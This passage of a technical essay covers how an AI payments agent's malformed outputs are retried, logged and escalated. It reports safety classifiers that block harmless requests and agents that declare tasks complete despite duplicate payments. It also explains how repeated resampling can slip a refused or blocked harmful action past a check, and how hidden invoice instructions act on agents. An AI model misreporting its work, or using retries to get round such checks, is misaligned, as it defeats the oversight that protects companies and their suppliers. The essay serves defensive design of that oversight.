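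Most of the saving comes from letting the first stage, which uses little compute, make mistakes. A false alarm at that stage triggers one run of the second classifier rather than a refusal, so Cunningham and colleagues could use a check that flags 100 times as much traffic as the whole system refuses. The example company can use a format check in the same way, sending 2% of steps to an automated reviewer that clears nearly all of them.

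The flag rate on ordinary traffic may still underestimate the rate for malformed outputs, because these are unusual by definition and an automated reviewer may flag more of them. Even a very low rate creates a lot of review work at scale. If a classifier flagged 0.05% of the company's million daily steps, people would have 500 cases to review each day, which would take 25 hours.

Some classifiers do far worse on difficult material. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested several on prompts that included attacks. Granite Guardian, an open model from IBM, caught 95.2% of the attacks but also flagged 64.5% of the harmless prompts. At that false alarm rate, people at the example company would have to review 12,900 malformed outputs a day, so the classifier would save them little work. The same study kept costs down with a filter built in stages. Fixed patterns settled 17.8%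 of the prompts and a small model on an ordinary processor settled another 80.4%, so only 1.9% needed a model on a graphics processor.

### The cost to users

A company's accounts show what it spends on reviewers, but the delays may mostly affect people outside the company. If the program holds 200 harmless payments, 200 suppliers get their money late.

AI providers have sometimes accepted a heavy burden of this kind. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company tuned Fable 5's safety classifiers cautiously to release the model sooner. The classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and sometimes caught harmless requests. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of queries above, because a session can contain many queries. SC Media's *Mythos level Fable model released to public* reported complaints from security professionals,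 one of whom said that the model rejected even requests to read a blog post.

The classifiers were broadest in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that many would be legitimate. This reasoning closely follows the threshold, since misuse could be catastrophic and a very large L justifies acting on a small p. About two months later, after the company had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it, blocked biology requests fell by about 85% in its tests. Much of the original burden on users therefore came from an imprecise classifier, and the company could remove it without giving up the protection it wanted. Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards for a later version, Fable 5.1, still block some harmless uses, though they produce fewer false positives than Fable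 5's did at launch.

Fable 5 also reduces w by falling back to a less capable model when a classifier fires, instead of refusing. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that, on one set of agent tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of those it handled itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on those that went to the weaker model. The difference is only a rough guide to what users lose, because the diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest. A payments company could offer a similar fallback, for example by paying a known supplier through its usual account while a reviewer checks the new payee.

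It also matters whether users know what has happened. Anthropic at first made one group of Fable 5's safeguards invisible because it could then target them more narrowly and keep false positives very low. The company later called this "the wrong tradeoff", in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, and then began telling users whenever the safeguard fired. A supplier who knows that a payment is on hold can send the missing account details instead of just waiting or complaining.

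Auditing avoids the delay but requires someone to keep, and sometimes read, other people's work. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, partly because, it says, some attacks become visible only across many requests. By default its staff can't read the stored conversations, and it logs any access by a person.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that some regulated firms objected to who would read their flagged work. Rules restrict who may see privileged legal documents or drug safety reports, and these firms already employ people with the necessary clearance and training. Under the new arrangement, the logs can stay in the customer's cloud and Anthropic's employees do not review them. The example company could have a similar problem if it hired an outside firm to read rejected payments,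 since an invoice memo can reveal a medical bill or a legal settlement. Its own accounts staff may cost more than $2.50 a case, but they are already allowed to see the invoices.

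## Setting the rules for resampling

The example company will resample most of its 20,000 malformed outputs a day. The rules for resampling determine how many cases reach a reviewer and whether anyone can later find a harmful case that resampling hid. For each malformed output, the program should follow these steps in order.

1. Repair the form, if that leaves the contents unchanged.
2. Check that the failed step has had no effect outside the program.
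3. Resample, up to a fixed limit.
4. Keep every rejected output, saving each one before the next attempt.
5. Hold whatever still fails, and pass it on.

### The limits of repair

A program can safely strip a code fence, but it can't supply text the model never wrote. *templar* (2026), which describes a system for producing radiology report templates, examined 409 raw outputs from locally run models. After the software removed code fences and reasoning blocks, 294 parsed. Most of the other 115 broke off before the end. Raising the length limit may not help, since four of the five Doubao models that the researchers screened stopped for length even though the request set no limit. In that case, the remaining options are to shorten the task or use a different model.

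Parser messages can also lead a repair program to make the wrong fix. Some models stopped one JSON object mid-string and started another, and the parser reported an invalid control character. A program that deleted the character could join two unfinished answers, perhaps combining the payee from one with the amount from the other. It is safer to repair only a short list of known wrappers and validate the result again.

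### Checking that nothing has taken effect

A call that fails its schema check normally doesn't reach the bank, so the program can retry it. Retrying is dangerous when the failure appears after the program has sent a call. The bank's response might time out, or the model might write two calls in one reply and the program might execute the first before rejecting the second. Asking the model for the whole reply again could then pay someone twice.

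An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Changing a supplier's address to a given value is idempotent, but sending $40,000 is not. Many payment services prevent duplicate payments with an idempotency key, a label the client attaches to a request so the service can recognise a repeat and return the original result. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, treats operations with side effects as unsafe to retry unless they offer this protection.

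According to *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), a retry is justified if the program has proof that the first attempt had no effect and can't take effect later, or if it can reuse a valid key. A lookup that finds no payment may not be enough proof, because the payment could still be in progress or could have gone through without appearing in the records yet.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) gave nine models tasks such as billing customers and made some of their requests time out. The strongest models duplicated an action in 0.5% of runs when a lookup could show what had happened, but in 56% when the first request was still in progress. Offering a key on every operation cut the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The agents declared the task complete in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate, so their own reports couldn't be relied on to reveal duplicates.

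The program should choose the key instead of leaving it to the model. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, the prompt included a second, invalid key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt labeled the invalid key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time. The payments program could create one key per invoice and reuse it for every attempt. The simulated billing service in Li's study, which follows the payment company Stripe, rejects a repeated key if the details have changed. With that rule, a retry that altered the amount of a completed payment would fail instead of sending a second payment.

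### Silent retries and retries that name the error

A silent retry sends the original request again without the failed output or the error message. The usual alternative shows the model both.

*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found silent retries more effective than retries with an error message. Its models played search games, including one where they explored a tree by choosing nodes next to those they had already visited. Software enforced the JSON format, so the errors were invalid choices, such as a node out of reach. The program allowed up to 20 silent retries per game, followed by up to five attempts with an error message. Models that saw their error often made the same invalid choice again. But the paper gives no figures, and the messages appeared only in games that had used up their silent retries. Those games were probably the hardest.

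A controlled experiment gives some support for retrying without showing the model its failed program. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Yuvraj Verma (2026; not the Verma of the schema study) gave three small coding models up to eight retries on each programming task they failed. The smallest model solved 74.9% of all tasks when it didn't see its failed program and 68.8% when it did, whether or not it also saw the test results. The largest model showed almost no gap. Models that saw their earlier program tended to copy it, and 33% to 68% of their retries were almost identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% when they didn't see it.

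Larger models may have the same weakness. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that including failed attempts in the prompt lowered performance on reasoning tasks by 10% to 20% across 11 models, and that the new errors resembled the old ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes, and that increasing model size does not fix this.

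In most of these tasks, though, the model had made substantive mistakes and needed a new approach. If the only error in a payment is the first character of the payee, the company wants the model to copy the rest of its previous attempt. A silent retry generates every field again, including an amount that was already correct.

There is also evidence that naming the error helps. Amit Verma's schema study had no silent retries, but its results for Claude Haiku 4.5 allow a rough comparison. The model put a code fence around every first attempt, so a silent retry, which is just another first attempt, would almost certainly have failed in the same way. After an error message, 240 of the 475 second attempts passed.

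Silent retries also depend on randomness. At a temperature setting of zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, the same request tends to produce the same reply. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) therefore recommends that the program state the problem, include the faulty reply, stop if the model repeats itself, and escalate to a person or a stronger model. Yuvraj Verma set the temperature to 0.8 for retries because the models otherwise returned identical programs. Some newer models, including the GPT-5.6 family and Claude Sonnet 5, don't accept a temperature setting and run at the provider's default.

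Whether a retry should name the error probably depends on the cause. If the log shows that a model makes the same mistake on most first attempts, a silent retry is a waste and the program should name the error at once. If the mistake is occasional, it is reasonable to start with one silent retry, then make one or two that name the error. A compromise would be to add the broken rule to the original request and leave out the failed output, which might keep the model from copying it, though Yuvraj Verma didn't test that combination.

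Few cases need many attempts. In Amit Verma's study, the first retry fixed at least 210 of the 229 failed first attempts by models other than Haiku. In the coding experiment, the first two retries produced about half the improvement possible with eight, and the last few added almost nothing. Three retries seems a sensible limit for the payments agent.

### What persistence shows

Whether a failure that persists through every retry is suspicious depends on how often harmful and harmless failures recur.

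Suppose a harmless failure recurs on each retry with probability 0.2 and a harmful one with probability 0.5. After three retries, 0.2³, or 0.8%, of the harmless failures remain, which leaves 160 of the company's 20,000 malformed outputs each day. The share of harmful failures that remain is 0.5³, or 12.5%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 16, so surviving three retries raises the odds that a failure is harmful from 1 in 200,000 to roughly 1 in 13,000.

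No one sees the other seven in eight harmful cases. The company has one harmful malformed output every ten days, but only one every 80 days would still be malformed after three retries. In the rest, a retry produced a valid output that may be just as harmful as the first, and the program executed it.

The next table varies the chance that a harmful failure recurs and keeps the harmless figure at 0.2.

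| Chance that a harmful failure recurs on each retry | Harmful cases left after three retries | Chance that a remaining case is harmful | One harmful case remains every |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 73% | 1 in 2,200 | 14 days |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 1 in 13,000 | 80 days |
| 0.2 | 0.8% | 1 in 200,000 | 3.4 years |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1 in 1.6 million | 27 years |

If harmful and harmless failures recur equally often on resampling, a persistent failure is as likely to be harmful as an average one. It is less likely to be harmful if harmful failures recur less often than harmless ones.

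Nobody seems to have measured which of these rows is realistic. A harmful failure might recur because a hidden instruction in an invoice is still there on the second attempt, but a harmless failure might also recur if its cause is in the input, such as a street address that starts with a digit. A capable model that receives the error message can also correct the format of a bad transfer as easily as that of a good one.

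Even the harmless rate varies widely. In Amit Verma's data, 47% of Haiku's retries failed, compared with 8% for the other eight models together. The company would have about 2,100 persistent cases a day at Haiku's rate and about 9 at the other models' rate, instead of 160. The rate also changes from one attempt to the next. A constant 47% would have left about 50 of Haiku's 475 failures after three retries, but only 24 remained. Nearly all the failures that remained after all retries in that study came from length limits, so persistence there mostly indicated a problem with the schema or the error message.

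Escalating only failures that persist after resampling is also a poor way to save money on review. Having people read the 160 remaining cases at $2.50 each costs $400 a day and finds one harmful case every 80 days. Automated review of all 20,000 first failures, with people checking what it flags, costs $450 a day and finds one every 12.5 days.

For the same reason, the program has to log the outputs that a retry replaced, even after a silent retry, which should hide the failed attempt from the model. At these recurrence rates, the company would store about 25,000 rejected outputs a day, or 50 megabytes at two kilobytes each. Each record should include the error, whether the retry was silent, and the output that the program accepted. A reviewer can then see whether the retry changed only the broken field or also the amount.

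### When retries weaken a safety check

Some schema rules guard against improper payments as well as formatting errors. For example, a schema may require the payee to be on a list of approved suppliers. A transfer to an unknown account then fails validation just as a missing bracket does, and an ordinary retry loop treats the two failures alike.

If an output has probability q of passing a check on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is

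1 − (1 − q)^n

If a harmful output has a 5% chance of passing the check on each attempt, one will get through 40% of the time in ten attempts, and 19% of the time in four (one attempt and three retries). The program stops at the first output that passes, so it selects whichever one the check failed to catch.

Harmless outputs gain little from the extra attempts, because most of them pass on the first one. Suppose the check passes 99% of harmless outputs and 5% of harmful ones. On a single attempt, a harmless output is about 20 times as likely to pass as a harmful one. With ten attempts, it is only 2.5 times as likely.

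The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. If the model writes the same forbidden transfer every time, the check will keep stopping it. If the error message explains why the transfer failed, the model may find a version that passes, and the chance of success rises with each attempt.

Refusals raise the same problem. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), which tests how well models produce random samples, counts refusals as failures, along with malformed and empty outputs, and resamples up to five times. This is harmless when the task is to draw random numbers. But if a payments model refused a fraudulent transfer 95% of the time, a program with the same rule would get the transfer through 26% of the time.

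The company should separate rules about form from rules meant to prevent harm. When an output breaks a harm-prevention rule, the program should hold the step and escalate it, even if a later attempt would have passed. It should also not tell the model why the step was blocked. Because someone then has to review every false alarm from the harm-prevention rules, those rules need to be narrow.

### Retry budgets and dead-letter queues

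Reliability engineers also worry that retries add work for servers that may already be overloaded. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives the example of a service that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, and the clients send those again a second later along with the next 10,100. The service now rejects 200, then 300, and may eventually crash, a pattern engineers call a retry storm.

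The example company's retries normally add little load. If one retry in five fails, its 20,000 malformed outputs a day require 24,800 extra model calls, or 2.5% of the total. But if a server fault made 30% of all outputs malformed and no retry helped, retrying each one three times would add 900,000 calls a day, nearly doubling the load on the faulty system.

A retry budget prevents this by limiting retries across a whole program, in addition to the limit on each request. Google suggests, for example, 60 retries a minute per process, after which the process stops retrying failed requests. Conference slides from 2018, published by USENIX, suggest limiting retries to 10% of outgoing requests. AWS's *Retry behavior* describes a quota in the default retry mode of the cloud provider's client software. The example company could set its budget at 5% of calls, twice its normal retry rate. During the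 server fault, the program would then make 50,000 retries instead of 900,000, and it would alert an engineer when it reached the budget.

Retries in several layers of a system multiply. The Amazon Builders' Library describes a stack of five services that each try three times, which can increase the load on the database at the bottom 243-fold. In Google's example, four attempts at each of three layers turn a single user action into 64 attempts. An AI agent can easily have three such layers, for instance a format-retry loop inside a task that restarts on failure, inside a job that a scheduler reruns. Over 64 attempts, the harmful output with a 5% chance of passing each time would have a 96% chance of getting through at least once. Only one layer should retry, and the others should pass the failure up.

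When the program reaches either limit, it should move the failed output to a dead-letter queue, where engineers keep messages that a system has stopped trying to process so that they don't block other work or get lost. Each entry for the payments agent should contain the invoice and all the rejected attempts, and the payment should stay on hold. The queue would gain about 160 entries on a normal day and 300,000 during the server fault. Nearly all the entries from the fault would need another run after the repair, not a reviewer. Before rerunning an old entry, the program should check that the payment is still due, because someone may have paid the invoice by hand.

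### Errors that the program should not retry

Google advises clients never to retry malformed requests, because they will never succeed. Similarly, AWS client software automatically retries only errors that are plausibly temporary, such as a dropped connection. Google's advice assumes that the client sends the same request again, whereas a resampled model writes a new one. Both companies recommend waiting longer between attempts when servers are overloaded, but waiting does not fix a badly formed payee.

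| Failure | Automatic retry? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dropped connection or overloaded server, before any action | Yes, after a delay | The cause usually passes |
| Invalid JSON or a badly formed field | Yes, if nothing has taken effect | The model writes a new output |
| Timeout after sending a payment | Only with the original idempotency key | The payment may have gone through |
| Truncation | Not with the same length limit | The next reply may break off too |
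| Refusal | No | Repeated attempts select a rare acceptance |
| Block by a safety rule or monitor | No | Repeated attempts weaken the safeguard |

The last row of the table covers OpenAI's instruction not to automatically retry a workflow that its misalignment monitoring has stopped. The program should also send no further actions for that conversation and show the error to the person responsible for the task. That person then compares what the agent did with what it was supposed to do, and reviews any changes it made. The API has no general way to resume the conversation.

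A carelessly written retry loop could easily miss this instruction, because the block arrives as an HTTP 403 error of type `invalid_request_error`, which looks like an ordinary mistake in the request. Only the code, `misalignment_policy_violation`, identifies the cause. If the program is streaming the reply, the error can also arrive after some of the output. The program therefore has to check for this code before applying its general retry rule. Otherwise, it may start a new conversation and give the agent another chance to do what the monitor stopped.

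## Choosing which malformed outputs to escalate

Human review of an average malformed output is worthwhile only if it averts a loss above $500,000, so the example company needs another reason to escalate one. Possible reasons include that the output asks for something outside the task, the step is irreversible or privileged, the output has already had an effect, or the failure persists after the program has reported the error. Some of these make harm more likely and others make it more severe, so they call for different responses.

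### Requests outside the task

A malformed output is often still readable. Suppose the payments agent is supposed to pay the building managers but instead writes a call that would email the company's supplier list to an outside address, and the call is missing a bracket. The missing bracket is weak evidence of a problem, but the request itself is much stronger evidence, because paying an invoice doesn't involve sending anyone the supplier list. The program should defer, since nothing has happened yet and a retry would only help the model write the same request correctly.

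A program can check whether a malformed output goes beyond the task by comparing the tool, payee and destination with what the task requires. It should compare what the call would do, not just the tool's name, because models often call a familiar tool by an old name. Suppose half of harmful malformed outputs go beyond the task, and one harmless output in 1,000 appears to. The likelihood ratio is then 500, which raises the chance of harm from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 400, so a $2.50 review is worthwhile if the harm would cost more than about $1,000. Both rates are invented, but the company could estimate the rate for harmless outputs from its own log.

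### Irreversible and privileged steps

Reviewing a step beforehand can prevent more of the loss when the step can't be undone, although being irreversible doesn't make it more likely to be harmful. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that the less repairable an action is, the more evidence and independent review it justifies before it happens. The response to an irreversible step is to defer, provided the expected saving passes the cost threshold.

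It can be hard to tell which steps are reversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tool calls into five classes, from those that only read data to those that nobody can undo. A call counts as exactly restorable only if it meets three requirements:

- There is a complete record of the earlier state.
- Whoever made the change can restore that state without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

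A bank transfer fails the last two, no matter how good the company's records are. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) also counts sending an email as irreversible, and even deleting a file from a remote store that the agent's software doesn't control.

Undoing a step can also cause damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring the saved copy of a file erased edits that someone else had made since. In another, removing a database table that the agent had created also removed a row that someone had later added to it.

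Malformed calls are especially hard to classify because the broken part may determine the damage. Waghmare and Sufi assume the tool's broadest effect unless the arguments clearly match a narrower case, and they treat unknown tools as irreversible. In *L3M* (2026), software similarly works out how reversible a tool is from what it can do, and a tool's own declaration can't make it count as easier to undo. Cautious defaults make sense because judgments differ. When Sufi rated 148 tools with an AI's help, only 75 ratings matched the project's draft list, and 67 were more severe.

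Privileged steps use powers that most of the agent's work doesn't need, such as granting access or changing a supplier's bank details. The company can undo these changes, but someone may use the access or receive a payment first, so it is safer to treat such steps as irreversible.

*Parallax* (2026) recommends human approval for all irreversible actions that affect outside systems. Under that policy, a person would review every payment, whether or not the AI's output was malformed. But this would take a lot of reviewers' time when an agent makes thousands of payments a day, and most of those payments are too small to justify it.

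### Outputs that have already had an effect

A malformed output should not have any effect. If one does, someone should investigate even if the result looks harmless, because other malformed calls may be getting through too. The network monitor Zeek raises a notice for the same reason when a server accepts an invalid request.

The company can no longer defer the step, so it should audit it immediately, while it may still be able to reverse some of the effect. The program should also hold any later steps that depend on it. For example, an agent might write two calls in one reply, the first to cancel an old payment and the second to make a new one. If the program executes the first but rejects the second, the supplier isn't paid, even though the agent did nothing suspicious.

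### Failures that persist

An error that persists across retries is informative only if the model received an accurate description of it. An error message that mentions only invalid JSON can fail to show that a field is too long, as happened with Claude Haiku 4.5. The schema may also conflict with the task, for example when a payee's only known name is a street address. An engineer should fix both problems, and neither is a reason to suspect the model.

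If neither explains the failure, the program has no valid output to run, so the step is already on hold. Someone has to deal with the unpaid invoice anyway and can read the rejected attempts at the same time. But repeated failure alone is weak evidence of harm. At the earlier figure of 1 in 13,000, a separate human review would be worthwhile only for losses above $32,500. An automated review is enough for most of these cases.

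### Combining independent signals

When several signals are present, the company can multiply the odds of harm by each signal's likelihood ratio. This works if the signals are independent among harmful steps and also among harmless steps, meaning that within each group, the presence of one signal doesn't make another more or less likely.

Suppose the company looks for three signals in its malformed payment calls. The figures are invented.

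| Signal | Share of harmful malformed outputs | Share of harmless malformed outputs | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The payee doesn't match the company on the invoice | 60% | 2% | 30 |
| The retry changes an amount that was already valid | 40% | 2% | 20 |
| The agent used a tool that invoices don't normally need | 30% | 2% | 15 |

If all three are present, the odds of harm are

1 / 200,000 × 30 × 20 × 15 = 0.045

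which is a probability of about 4%. A $2.50 review is then worthwhile if it averts a loss above about $60.

Few harmful cases will have all three signals. If the signals are independent, only 7.2% of harmful malformed outputs will (60% × 40% × 30%), or about one every 139 days. The company should therefore score each case on the signals it has, instead of requiring all three. The score should also account for missing signals. The third signal is absent from 70% of harmful outputs and 98% of harmless ones, so its absence multiplies the odds of harm by 0.71. When a case has the first two signals but not the third, the chance of harm is about 1 in 470, and a review is worthwhile if the potential loss is above about $1,200.

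Some systems add weighted signals instead. *DAAF* (2026), a method for diagnosing agents' failures, computes an anomaly score from the share of tool results that contain errors (weighted 0.5), the share of calls that repeat an earlier one (0.3), and whether the final reply is empty (0.2). Adding weights is equivalent to multiplying likelihood ratios if each weight is the logarithm of its signal's ratio. Other weights can still give a useful ranking, but their total can't be converted directly into a probability of harm.

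*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested how much combining weak signals helps detect attacks. Each attack consisted of three faint anomalies affecting the same person or service a few hours apart, such as a login outside working hours, a new device and an unusual amount of reading. Rules that looked for single events caught 25% of the attacks. A method that added up the anomalies and gave rare ones more weight caught 70%, with 30 false alarms a day. The most sensitive method caught 88% but raised hundreds of false alarms. With a limit of 10 false alarms a day, the weighted method caught 37% and the single-event rules caught none.

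### Signals that share a cause

A badly scanned invoice could set off all three of the company's signals at once. The agent might misread the supplier's name, read the amount differently on the retry, and use a search tool to identify the supplier.

Suppose 1% of harmless malformed outputs come from bad scans, and each of these has all three signals. Each signal still appears in 2% of harmless outputs overall, so the company would still measure ratios of 30, 20 and 15. But all three appear together in 1% of harmless outputs, instead of the eight in a million expected if the signals were independent, so the true ratio for the combination is 7.2 rather than 9,000.

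| Harmless malformed outputs that come from bad scans | True combined ratio | Chance of harm with all three signals | Loss above which a review is worthwhile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9,000 | 1 in 23 | $58 |
| 0.01% | 667 | 1 in 300 | $750 |
| 0.1% | 72 | 1 in 2,800 | $7,000 |
| 1% | 7.2 | 1 in 28,000 | $69,000 |

At 1%, all three signals together are weaker evidence than a mismatched payee alone, because bad scans always produce all three and harmful steps seldom do. The signals can also share a cause in harmful cases. If a single hidden instruction produced all three in 30% of those cases, the ratio in the last row would rise to 30, still far below 9,000.

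The company can test whether the signals are independent without finding any harmful cases. Among 20,000 malformed outputs a day, three independent signals would coincide in a harmless one about once every six days. If they coincide 20 times a day, they almost certainly share a cause, and the company should measure the combination as a single signal. Some overlaps are obvious in advance. For example, a truncated reply is often also missing a bracket and a field, and the program should count these as one signal.

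Combining signals is also only worthwhile if it outperforms the best single signal. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) found that a carefully set threshold on one signal was a simple and effective way to monitor a model, and left combining signals to future work.

### Risk-based alerting

Many security teams already combine signals through risk-based alerting. The software gives each alert a risk score and adds up the scores for each computer or user. An analyst investigates only when the total is high enough. Several companies have reported large improvements, but there was no systematic test until *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) evaluated five hypotheses about which alerts are real.

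The study used eight sets of alerts, one from a company's live network with a simulated attack and seven from test networks. For each hypothesis, it ranked the alerts by risk and measured how often a real alert ranked above a false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| An alert is riskier if… | Mean score | Datasets above chance | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different types of alert occur around it (variety) | 0.87 | 8 of 8 | 0.0039 |
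| Many alerts occur around it (accumulation) | 0.81 | 7 of 8 | 0.012 |
| Its rule has a high severity level | 0.72 | 6 of 8 | 0.016 |
| Its timing is irregular | 0.57 | 5 of 8 | 0.42 |
| Its type is rare | 0.48 | 3 of 8 | 0.63 |

Variety, accumulation and severity ranked real alerts higher, while rarity and irregular timing did not significantly beat chance. A weighted combination of all five scored 0.92 on datasets that Uetz and colleagues had not used to set the weights. In one dataset, 44 of 9,186 alerts were real. An analyst who read the top tenth of the combined ranking would have found 43 of them, compared with about 29 in the top tenth ranked by severity alone.

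None of these datasets involved AI agents, but the results suggest that the example company should group its signals by agent run, invoice sender and payee account, so that a mismatched payee and a changed amount on the same invoice appear together. Under the variety hypothesis, those two signals are more worrying than 30 identical missing brackets.

The company should be more careful about how it interprets accumulated failures. A burst across unrelated tasks is probably a server fault, whereas a burst confined to one sender's invoices is worth auditing. Format errors have no severity level, but the company could judge them by how much damage the affected step could do.

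### Rare and new failures

The poor result for rarity is evidence against escalating a failure only because nobody has seen it before.

Uetz and colleagues explain that even when attacks are rare, their alerts may not be, because one attack can set off thousands. In one dataset, web errors from an attack made up 31% of all alerts and came in two short bursts. Harmless logins to a mail server made up 62% but were spread over the day. Ranking by rarity over a one-day window scored 0.07, which means it put the alerts in almost the reverse of the right order. The same method scored 0.99 on another dataset, so rarity can work well, but a company can't know in advance whether it will.

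Four of the datasets covered less than two hours, and the longest window was one day. Uetz and colleagues therefore did not test failures that first appear after six months of records, which are different from failures that are merely rare on a given day.

Yang and colleagues suggest, by contrast, that rare combinations of alerts could help isolate true attacks. They gave each computer a daily rareness score, and all three attacks they could test had unusually high scores, but three is a very small sample. The score also adds up the rareness of every distinct type of alert on the computer that day, so a computer with many types can score highly even if none is very rare. The score therefore partly measures variety, which was the best predictor in Uetz and colleagues' tests.

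In one of the three attacks, someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency and set off only one related alert. The centre had added rules for this behaviour after missing an earlier case. A rare alert from a rule written for a known threat is much better evidence than a rare alert in general.

A model or schema upgrade is a common, harmless cause of new format failures and can produce thousands of them in a day. If a new failure has no other warning sign, the program should save the output, resample, and send the saved output to an engineer to classify. If the payee is also wrong, the program should escalate for that reason.

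### Waiting for more evidence

The best version of Uetz and colleagues' method uses alerts from both before and after an event, which for variety means waiting 30 minutes. When they used only earlier alerts, the combined score fell from 0.92 to 0.75. Waiting for more evidence can therefore improve a decision considerably, but a harmful step may cause damage in the meantime.

Ögüt, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2008), in *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, worked out how long a firm should wait before acting on an alarm. Under a waiting-time policy, a firm waits to see whether more signals arrive, instead of acting on every alarm or ignoring them all. They derived the optimal wait using dynamic programming, which chooses each action by taking into account the best choices available later.

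The optimal policy is hard to use in practice. A simpler "myopic" policy, which considers only the immediate costs, behaved much like it in simulations. The myopic policy also did better than several common rules, including "m-strike" rules, which act after a fixed number of signals. According to *The Configuration and Waiting Time Policies for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008), a firm can reduce its costs significantly by adjusting the detector's settings as well as choosing how long to wait.

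The example company could make a similar short-term calculation. Suppose an agent that has read outside text is updating supplier records and produces a malformed output. The chance of harm is 1 in 4,000, and if something is wrong, each further hour adds $1,000 of clean-up work. Letting the agent continue for an hour therefore costs 25 cents on average. If no further signal appears in 90% of such cases and the company can close them without a human review, waiting saves $2.25, so the company should wait.

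Now suppose the next step is a $40,000 payment that the company could not recover. Letting it go ahead would cost $10 on average, so the program should hold it. Holding the payment while waiting for more signals is safe, but the delay costs $4 an hour, so waiting would cost more than the $2.25 it saves. A reviewer should look at the payment immediately.

Waiting is too dangerous when the harm could become permanent before more evidence arrives. *Autonomic Intrusion Response in Distributed Computing using Big Data* (2018) cites an estimate that a skilled intruder has an 80% chance of success if defenders take 10 hours to respond, and 95% if they take 20. An AI agent can act much faster than a person, so it may be safe to wait only minutes.

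Acting early also has drawbacks. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) finds that, even with perfect detection, responding midway through an intrusion is sometimes worse in the long run than resetting the system occasionally. Hammar (2024), in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, treats the response as a balance between stopping attacks quickly and keeping services running.

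### The decision table

The next table combines these conditions into a rule. It covers only failures that the program may retry, so refusals, safety blocks and payments with an unknown outcome follow the earlier rules. The program applies the first row that fits.

| What the program finds | Response |
| --- | --- |
| The output has already had an effect | Hold any dependent steps, and have a person audit it immediately |
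| The output asks for something outside the task | Defer without retrying |
| The step is irreversible or privileged, and a review would save more than it costs, including the delay | Defer |
| The failure persists after the program named the error, and the schema doesn't explain it | Keep the step on hold and send the attempts to automated review |
| Other warning signals are present, and the step is reversible | Repair or resample, then audit while the company can still undo the step |
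| A repair would leave the contents unchanged | Repair and log |
| The failure is new, with no other warning signal | Resample, and send the example to an engineer |
| Anything else | Resample and keep the rejected output |

The payments agent writes a $180 payment to a regular supplier and wraps the JSON in a code fence. The contents pass every check once the program strips the fence. The program logs the repair, and the payment then goes through the same checks as any other valid payment. If the model fences nearly everything it writes, the fence carries no information about harm. If the model had never used fences before, an engineer might want to know why it started, but the change would not be a reason to hold the payment.

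Suppose an agent clearing out duplicate files needs to delete `/invoices/2019/duplicates`, but its reply reaches the length limit after `/invoices/2019`. If a program repaired the JSON by adding the missing quotation mark and bracket, it would create a valid command to delete the whole year's invoices. The program must therefore discard the fragment and ask again with a higher limit.

Truncation is hardly evidence of bad intent, so whether the complete command needs review before it runs depends on whether the company can recover the files. If it has a backup that it can restore without overwriting newer work, the program can run the deletion and audit it afterwards. If these are the only copies, the deletion is irreversible. Suppose one such command in 50,000 would delete something important, at a cost of $500,000. The expected loss is $10 per command, so a $2.50 review that catches 90%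 of mistakes saves $9 on average. The program should wait for the review, since deleting old files is rarely urgent.

The payments agent reads an untrusted invoice from outside the company, then writes a malformed call to transfer $9,000 to `888_7th_avenue`. The chance of harm is 1 in 4,000, so the expected loss is $2.25. A human review would cost more than that, so the program resamples and sends both attempts to automated review for two cents.

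Suppose the invoice names a different company from the payee. If this mismatch has a likelihood ratio of 30 in this context, the chance of harm rises to about 1 in 134 and the expected loss to $67, so the program should defer the payment. It should not multiply the odds again for having read outside text, because the 1 in 4,000 figure already accounts for that.

Some evidence suggests that tracking what an agent has read is useful. Waghmare and Sufi applied a rule to recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The rule required approval when an agent had read data, including web pages, and then tried to send something to a destination not on an approved list. It flagged all 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. A simpler rule based only on whether a call read or wrote data flagged 18 of them.

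The stricter rule added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. But both rules produced about 1.6 approval requests per harmless run, far too many for a company with a million steps a day. The example company could instead apply the stricter rule only to the 200 malformed outputs a day from agents that have read outside text and can move money.

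## What false alarms do to human reviewers

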